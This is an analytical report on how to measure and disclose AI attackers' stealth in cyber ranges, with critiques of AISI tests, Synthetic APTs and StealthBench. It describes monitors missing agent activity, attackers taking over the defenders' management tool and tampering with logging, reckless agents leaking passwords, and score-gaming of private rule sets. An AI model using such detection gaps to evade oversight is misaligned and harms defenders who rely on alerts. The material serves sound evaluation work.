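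Attackers can already read public rule collections. A list of local suppressions is more sensitive because it shows where a particular defense has gaps. The simplest protection is to publish the list after scoring and change the suppressions before the next test. Anyone who copies a real organization's settings should also replace them with invented equivalents, because the organization will still be using them.

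A lab can check for this kind of overfitting by scoring the same runs against two rule sets of similar difficulty, one public and one private. Suppose an older model has a stealth score of 50% on both, and its successor scores 80% on the public set and 52% on the private one. Over enough runs, that pattern would suggest the successor had adapted to the public rules. If it scored about 80% on both, the improvement would look genuine.

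Vendors may object to publication for commercial reasons, or a license may restrict what a lab can publish. AMTSO's standard lets a vendor list as "exceptions" the disclosed items that the tester mustn't make public. A stealth report can do the same, as long as it marks each such field "withheld at the vendor's request" instead of leaving it out. Readers can then see where the uncertainty is and won't mistake the gap for an oversight. Even then, the version number and content date usually aren't secret, and another customer could use them to look for the same product.

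Some terms go beyond confidentiality and affect which results are published. AVLab lets developers opt out after seeing initial test data, and in a dispute it may drop the contested samples, withhold a product's results or publish them under an anonymous name. A lab that accepts terms like these in a stealth test should disclose them. Otherwise readers won't know that they are seeing only the results vendors allowed, or that an agent's score could depend on which products dropped out.

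A fixed rule set will also lack rules for new tools after two years, so agents will seem to improve even if they don't. Changing the set too often is no better, because it makes results hard to compare. Shen and colleagues found it hard to compare MITRE's rounds because the categories and score definitions kept changing. There were six detection categories in 2018 and five in 2022, with no official translation between most of them. AVLab raised the pass mark for its top certificate from 99% to 99.6% in 2026, so two products with that certificate can now have met different standards.

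When a lab replaces its rule set, it can keep stealth scores comparable by scoring the older agents' saved telemetry under both sets. Suppose model A scored 60% for stealth on the 2026 set and model B scores 55% on the 2027 set. If A's old runs score only 45% on the 2027 set, B is ten points ahead under the same rules. This works only if the lab still has the old telemetry and it contains the logs the new rules need. Garside reports that the software in the Defence Cyber Marvel exercise deleted data after ten days, which suited the exercise but would rule out rescoring.

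No shared set of detection rules can resemble every organization. A shared set is for comparing agents, and a hospital that wants to know whether it would notice an AI attacker still needs its own test.

### Committing to a private rule set

Keeping the rules private protects them, but the assessor could then change them after seeing the results. A cryptographic hash can rule that out. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different string. For a modern function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash. AVLab already uses SHA-256 to find duplicate malware samples.

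The procedure has five steps:

1. Put the rules, thresholds, suppressions and counting criterion in one file.
2. Add a long random number to the file.
3. Publish the file's hash, with a date, before the first run.
4. Run the test and publish the scores.
5. Release the file on a date announced in advance, so that anyone can calculate the hash and compare it.

The random number is needed because some configurations are easy to guess. If an outsider knows everything except whether ten particular rules are on, there are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible files, and a computer could hash them all in a moment to see which one matches. A random number of 128 bits or more makes this search infeasible.

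A matching hash proves that the file hasn't changed since publication. It doesn't prove that the range used those settings, so the lab should also hash the configuration it exports before each run. A hash also doesn't show whether the rules were any good.

An assessor could also cheat by publishing hashes for ten different rule sets and later revealing only the one that gave the preferred score. To prevent this, the assessor can publicly register one hash per study, or announce how many sets it has committed to and release all of them. The release date also matters, because readers can't use a hash to check a file that is never released.

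Private rule sets also leak through use, because a developer who can submit version after version of a model and see each score can keep whatever changes raise the score without reading a rule. Limiting submissions and reporting scores in broad bands, such as steps of ten percentage points, both slow this down. Eventually the lab has to retire the set and publish it, which gives other labs a new public set.

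### Showing the record to a reviewer

When some settings can never be published, a lab can show the full record to an outside reviewer under a confidentiality agreement. AMTSO's audit rule is a modest precedent, since it lets a participating vendor check its own product's configuration through logs, screenshots or videos, and encourages testers to give vendors access to the test environment.

A statement that someone "reviewed" the configuration isn't very useful by itself. The reviewer should state publicly whether the exported settings matched the record before and after the runs, whether any rule changed after the first attack, which suppressions covered accounts or computers that the agent used, and how many false alerts a day the reviewer counted in the logs. Readers can learn a lot from these answers about how far to trust the score, and publishing them reveals little about the rules.

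Under this arrangement, readers have to trust the reviewer instead of the lab, and the reviewer may have interests of their own. A product vendor understands its settings best but might want the agent to be caught. The model's developer might prefer a low score before a release or a high one for publicity. A reviewer paid by neither is preferable, though they will need time to learn the product. The report should state who the reviewer was, who paid them and what they were allowed to see. AMTSO warns that following its standard doesn't assure accurate results, and a review doesn't assure them either.

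A hash and a reviewer work well together because the hash fixes the file's contents before the test and the reviewer confirms that the range used that file. A small lab that can't find a reviewer can still publish the seven minimum fields and a hash of the rest, which takes an afternoon at most.

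## Judging published stealth results for AI models

Papers on AI attackers seldom come with a full disclosure record, so readers usually have to piece the detection configuration together from the text. Five questions cover most of what they need:

1. What counted as detection?
2. Which rules ran?
3. What had the testers muted or switched off?
4. Was there benign activity on the network?
5. Could the alerts affect the run, for example by blocking the agent or warning a defender?

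Some published studies don't measure stealth. Such a study may still be a good test of whether a model can break in, but its success rate shouldn't be used as a stealth score.

### Two ranges without a security team

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes AISI's April 2026 test on "The Last Ones", a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished in three of ten runs and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

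Nothing counted as detection in this test. The range had no active defenders or defensive tooling, and the model was not penalized for actions that would normally trigger alerts. AISI says it therefore can't be sure whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

Even if AISI saved enough telemetry to apply detection rules afterwards, the scores would be hard to interpret. A model that isn't penalized for noise has no reason to avoid it, so the logs wouldn't show how quiet it could be. The two models also completed different numbers of steps. If every completed step raised one alert, Mythos Preview would average 22 alerts and Opus 4.6 would average 16, so the better attacker would look 38% noisier only because it completed more steps.

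The AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in April that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to reveal differences between the best models, and that it planned to build ranges with monitoring, endpoint detection and response (EDR), and real-time incident response. That autumn, two models became the first to beat Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the range has stronger security controls than another range, The Last Ones, and no deliberately planted way in. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the test.

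Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, summarizes the technical report. The simulated company has separate Windows networks for its offices, its administrators and its researchers. Each model started on a Linux machine with network access but no Windows login, and had to recover a stored form of the main administrator's password for the research network. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

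| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

(An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra.)

Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy had automated endpoint protection, but it had no SOC, and no person or AI system responded to incidents. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) correctly concludes that the test doesn't show whether a model could avoid detection. Even if the endpoint software raised an alert in the first minute of every run, the success rates would still be 100%.

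Anyone who wants to use Zero Energy as evidence about stealth should check the technical report for the endpoint product's rules, mode and alerts. If the product was in detect-only mode, the models' success would not show how well it protects a network. If it was in blocking mode, it failed to stop GPT-6.2 Astra in 12 attempts, which is decent evidence against it. (By the same calculation as for ten clean runs, the true rate at which it stops this model could still be as high as 22%.) In either mode, success doesn't show how many alerts there were. An agent could trigger dozens of blocks and alerts, try something else each time, and still reach its goal.

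The run times are more useful. At the median, a security team that got a usable alert about GPT-6.2 Astra in the first hour would have had over 14 hours to act. That is enough time for a team on duty, but either model's median run would fit between Friday evening and Monday morning at the regional hospital. The run times also make the two models hard to compare. If both made the same number of login attempts, spread evenly over their median runs, GPT-6.2 Astra would make 2.8 times as many in any ten-minute period, and a rule that counts failed logins might catch only that model.

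Other settings could also affect alerts. AISI turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects login secrets in memory, because it didn't work well on the range's virtual machines. Internet access was off throughout, according to Thesis9. If that applied to the endpoint software too, any detection that depends on the vendor's cloud would have been missing.

A mistake in the router's setup also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer servers, so any alerts that the skipped steps would have raised are missing. Zorz reports that the models could also make their connections appear to come from inside the range. An assessor who matched alerts to actions by network address might therefore have linked them to the wrong computer. In the next version, AISI plans to test two starting points separately, one outside the network and one with an existing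 foothold. Separating them would also help with stealth scores, since a run that starts outside has more chances to raise an alert.

### Two monitors in one cloud environment

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has also tested models against its own systems. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise on a staging copy (a separate version that engineers use for testing) of AISI's research platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud. The attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data or steal credentials.

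The models found real flaws. For less than £150, a single model found an attack that chained five independent steps and let an ordinary user reach other users' work.

The detection systems and defenses in staging exactly mirrored those in production. This is the most valuable detail for judging stealth, because no other study here comes as close to a working organization's configuration. Two systems monitored the environment. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced one, which scans the cloud environment and has a small sensor on each host, flagged some of the aggressive behavior, including repeated attempts to assume credentials and unexpected network traffic.

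The agent would have had a perfect stealth score against the basic system alone, but the other system gave the defenders something to investigate. The agent, task and environment were the same, so only the monitoring explains the difference.

AISI doesn't name either product or say how many alerts the advanced one raised, or when. "Some" could mean most of the attack or a few clumsy actions after the agent had already reached the data. AISI tested several models but doesn't separate the detections by model, so readers can't tell which was detected least. The omissions are understandable, since AISI still relies on these defenses, but another lab couldn't reproduce the result.

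A test environment can have the same detection settings as production without the same user activity. AISI says the staging environment was completely separate from production and held no real data, but it doesn't say how much ordinary work went on there. In production, researchers presumably use credentials and move data all day, so traffic that looked unexpected in staging might look normal. The advanced detection system could therefore have performed better in the test than it would on the live platform.

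The exercise also used three methods of attack, only two of which ran actions in the live environment. In the third, a model reviewed source code, which gave the monitors nothing to detect. An assessor who pooled all three would get a higher stealth score just by including more code reviews. AISI reports its detection result for the autonomous agent, which is the right unit for a stealth test.

### Timing an AI defender

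In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone and colleagues put an AI defender on the network and measured how long the defender took to notice the attacker. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to imitate one of five well-known hacking groups. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a much smaller model. Each combination ran once on an enterprise range of about 20 computers and once on a military range of about 15, making 20 experiments.

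The defender had 30 minutes to prepare before the attack, which lasted about five and a half hours. Detection time ran from the attacker's first observable action to the defender's first alert, log entry or response. A detection time of 20 minutes might therefore mean that a line appeared in a log or that the defender had begun to block the attacker.

| Range | Defender | Detection times (minutes, approximate) | Never detected | No time given |
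|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | Opus 4.6 | 21, 30, 49, 121 | 1 | 0 |
| Enterprise | alias2-mini | 8, 35, 120 | 2 | 0 |
| Military | Opus 4.6 | 10, 14, 23, 35, 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Military | alias2-mini | 16 | 1 | 3 |

The number of undetected attacks is unclear. The count is three in the paper's text but four in its table, and another three attacks have no detection time because of a crash, a stalemate and a defender whose session ended early. The attacker's stealth score could therefore be anywhere from 15% (three of 20, using the text's count) to 35% (seven of 20, using the table's count and treating the other three as undetected).

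Average detection times have a similar problem, because an undetected attack has no detection time. On the enterprise range, the median is 35 minutes without the three undetected attacks. It rises to about 85 minutes when those attacks are counted as longer than all the others, as they should be.

The measure also depends heavily on who reads the alerts. In one military experiment, the attacker made over 80,000 password guesses, and alias2-mini never detected them. Password guessing was one of the main things that exposed attackers in the other experiments, often through Wazuh alerts, so Wazuh may well have raised alerts here too. The paper's criterion makes this one of the stealthiest attacks in the study, though it could be one of the least stealthy under the "any alert" criterion.

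The paper doesn't list Wazuh's rules, and the detection configuration probably also changed during the experiments. The defenders could alter firewalls and services, and in two enterprise experiments the first detection came from a script that the defender had apparently set up itself. Two defenders that started with the same rules could therefore end up with different ones.

The attackers changed the defenses too. In eight of the ten enterprise experiments, they took over Velociraptor, a tool the defenders used to manage computers, and sent commands through it. Some also interfered with Wazuh, so a lack of new log entries after that isn't evidence of stealth.

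The main text describes no simulated users, but both ranges contained malware and other traces of earlier break-ins. The defender was supposed to clean these up during its head start, and anything it missed could have raised an alert that looked like a detection of the new attacker.

#### Why one range fell and the other held

Balassone and colleagues classify all ten enterprise experiments as compromises and none of the ten military ones. Differences between the ranges other than their detection rules could explain this result, so it does not show that the military range had better detection, even though its detection times were shorter.

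The enterprise range had preset passwords on its network equipment and monitoring tools, and few barriers once the attacker was inside. The military range was split into sections that the attackers mostly couldn't move between. The same research group had earlier found that an AI attacker with no opponent needed about four hours to take over the whole enterprise range and about 48 hours for the military one. A five-and-a-half-hour attack is therefore long enough to take over the enterprise range but is only about 11% of the time needed for the military one.

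Detection time was a poor guide to the outcome. The fastest detection, at eight minutes, came in an experiment where the attacker later took over every computer. In the military experiment with the 80,000 guesses, the attacker went unnoticed but made no progress. Balassone and colleagues attribute that failure to the military range's internal barriers. On the enterprise range, they found that changing the default passwords before the attack helped more than anything else the defenders did.

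The ten-to-nothing split is also slightly overstated. The paper defines a compromise as control of the Windows domain or of at least three computers. In one enterprise experiment, the attacker took two firewalls and got no further, but the paper counts it as a compromise. In one military experiment, the attacker also took two computers, after the defender's session had ended, and the paper counts it as a defense. These two classifications are hard to reconcile, but the broad pattern holds.

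The study is better evidence about network design than about stealth. It used only one attacker model, so it can't rank models by stealth. An experiment to isolate the effect of the rules would have to change them while keeping the range, passwords, defender and time limit fixed.

### Judges in place of detection rules

StealthBench uses AI judges instead of detection rules to decide whether an agent was stealthy. Dawson and Wood based it on 11 incidents in which AI agents searching for security flaws had behaved carelessly. They turned these into 14 small web-application tasks, each with a stealthy and a reckless way to succeed. Eight models each tried every task five times, for a total of 560 runs. Three judges then read the full record of each run, including every command and its output, and decided by majority vote.

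The main score is the safe success rate, the share of valid runs in which the agent solved the task and passed the judges. No model exceeded 54%. The "reckless solve rate" is the share in which the agent solved the task but failed the judges. The two rates add up to the overall success rate.

The safe success rate is better than a count of quiet runs alone, because an agent that does nothing can't score well, but it still mixes ability with stealth. Suppose one model solves 90% of tasks, with 50% safe and 40% reckless, while another solves 55%, with 50% safe and 5% reckless. Their safe success rates are the same, although the judges approved only 56% of the first model's successes and 91% of the second's. Readers therefore need to see the reckless success rate as well as the safe one.

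With 70 runs per model, a score of 54% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points if the runs are independent. Five attempts at the same task probably aren't independent, so small differences in score are weak evidence that one model is stealthier than another. The prompt also doesn't mention stealth, so the scores measure how the models behave by default, not how quiet they could be if asked.

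#### What the judges measure

The judges look for six kinds of failure. Two of them, setting off defensive systems and taking unnecessary actions that add noise, are close to what a detection rule measures. The others are leaking passwords, damaging the target, leaving identifying information in its logs, and mixing private notes into reports.

A run can therefore fail the judges without raising an alert, or pass them and still raise alerts. If an agent pastes a stolen password into a report for its client, the judges should fail the run, but no rule on the target's network would detect this. If an agent uses PsExec once, for a good reason and without damaging anything, the judges might well pass the run, even though that one command could raise three Sigma alerts.

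Replacing rules with judges therefore moves the dependence on configuration into the judges' criteria. The written criteria for each task do the job of a rule set, and the vote is a threshold. Suppose that each judge independently finds fault with 30% of runs:

| Votes needed to fail a run | Runs that pass |
|---|---|
| One of three | 34% |
| Two of three | 78% |
| All three | 97% |

The same agent could score 34% or 97% with the same judges and the same criteria, though real judges tend to agree more often than this, which would narrow the range. StealthBench also counts an unreadable answer from a judge as a vote to fail the agent, which makes the agent look less stealthy. Missing data has the opposite effect in most log-based tests.

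Dawson and Wood report that their judges agreed on the handling of passwords but disagreed on unnecessary noise, which matters most to someone who wants to know about alerts. They list comparison with human experts as future work. The 11 original records all contain a failure, so a judge that always answered "failure" would get them all right. Checking for false accusations also requires records without a failure.

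*PentestJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2025) compared its AI judge with human experts. It breaks the assessment of a simulated attack into a tree of ever smaller criteria, ending in yes-or-no questions about the agent's goals, security or technique. The judge can search the record of the run to answer these questions. The best model tested as a judge reached an F1 score of 0.83 against the experts' answers.

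Judges with similar overall scores struggled with different kinds of questions, so switching to another judge with the same F1 score may still change a lab's stealth results. Agreement with experts shows that the judge applies the criteria as they would, not that a hospital's software would have raised an alert.

Judges do have advantages. They can recognize careless behavior that nobody has written a rule for, and a lab can apply the same criteria to runs from very different networks. Because judges work on saved records, another lab can regrade old runs with new judges. They also suit a company that wants to hire an AI agent for authorized security testing but worries about leaked passwords or deleted data.

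To find out whether judges can also predict detection, an assessor would need to score the same runs with both judges and detection rules, then compare the results run by run. The two methods can produce the same average while disagreeing about every run. For example, if judges fail ten of 20 runs and the rules catch only the other ten, both methods give a stealth score of 50%.

### What the studies disclosed

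The table puts the five questions to each study. The judge-based ones have no detection rules, so their entries describe the nearest equivalent.

| Study | What counted as detection | Rules | Muted or switched off | Benign activity | Could alerts affect the run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Mythos Preview | Nothing | None; no defensive tooling | Not applicable | Not stated | No |
| AISI's Zero Energy, per Zorz | Success meant reaching the goal | Automated endpoint protection | Credential Guard off | No real users | Only through automatic blocking, if it was on |
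| AISI, cloud exercise | A security event flagged by a monitor | Same as production; products unnamed | Same as production; no list | Not stated; no real data | Not stated |
| Balassone and colleagues | The AI defender's first alert, log entry or response | Wazuh 4.3.10 on the enterprise range; rules not listed | Not listed | None described; traces of old break-ins | Yes, the defender could respond |
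| Dawson and Wood | A failing vote from two of three AI judges | Written criteria for each task | Not applicable | Not part of the score | No, the judges grade finished runs |
| PentestJudge | Yes-or-no answers from an AI judge | A tree of criteria | Not applicable | Not part of the score | No, the judge reads finished runs |

The AISI cloud exercise and *Synthetic APTs* give the most detail about detection software, but neither lists its suppressions or reports how many false alerts the defenders would have had to read, so a reader can't tell whether the hospital could tolerate either configuration.

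Only StealthBench lets readers compare the stealth of several models under the same criteria. The other studies tested a single attacker model, didn't separate detections by model, or measured something else. Comparing these studies by date can't show whether newer models are stealthier, because each study defines detection differently.

Success on a range is a poor substitute for a stealth score, because a model can improve at attacking without improving much at evasion. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on sets of short challenges. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, against 94% for Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting software flaws, against 85%. On evasion, Astra scored 52% and Sol scored 51%.

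So the model that solved Zero Energy in every completed run scored barely higher on evasion than one that never solved it. The two tests differ in many ways, and a reader would need to know what counted as evasion before relying on the 52%. The models may also be equally stealthy, or the challenges may be too coarse to distinguish them. If half the challenges were very easy and half nearly impossible, most models would score around 50%. Still, the result doesn't support the assumption that a better attacker is automatically stealthier.

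### Whether defenders will notice AI attacks

The same questions apply to official and expert statements about AI attackers. In spring 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that attacks by AI raise alerts that defenders can notice. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, forecasts that AI agents will be harder to detect. They could both be right, because the NCSC was describing present attacks and IAPS is predicting future ones.

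The NCSC's view holds only for a defender whose rules are on, whose logs arrive and who has time to read the alerts. *Synthetic APTs* partly supports that view. The attackers scanned networks and guessed passwords in ways that Wazuh could detect, and Balassone and colleagues saw none of the traditional methods for hiding an attack. Yet some defenders noticed nothing. In AISI's cloud exercise, an organization with only the basic alerting system would have received no alert. Hugging Face did receive alerts, but their severity was too low to page anyone.

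Zero Energy doesn't refute the NCSC's view, because nobody was there to notice the attacks. Constantin reports that the NCSC responded to the result in December by urging organizations to reassess their resilience. This is sensible advice even if the attacks were noisy, since a noisy attack can still succeed in the middle of the night.

The IAPS forecast that agents will be "harder to detect" needs a point of comparison. It could mean that future agents will raise fewer alerts under today's rules, or that they will still be harder to detect after defenders have improved their rules. The first is easier to test, by running successive models against the same fixed rules. The second depends on how quickly defenders adapt, since an agent that raises fewer alerts than its predecessors under the 2026 rules might not do so under the 2028 rules.

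There is little evidence of a trend so far. Irregular's scores for two successive OpenAI models differ by one percentage point. A single pair of scores from one company is too little to conclude that stealth has stopped improving, particularly when other hacking skills have improved so much since April.
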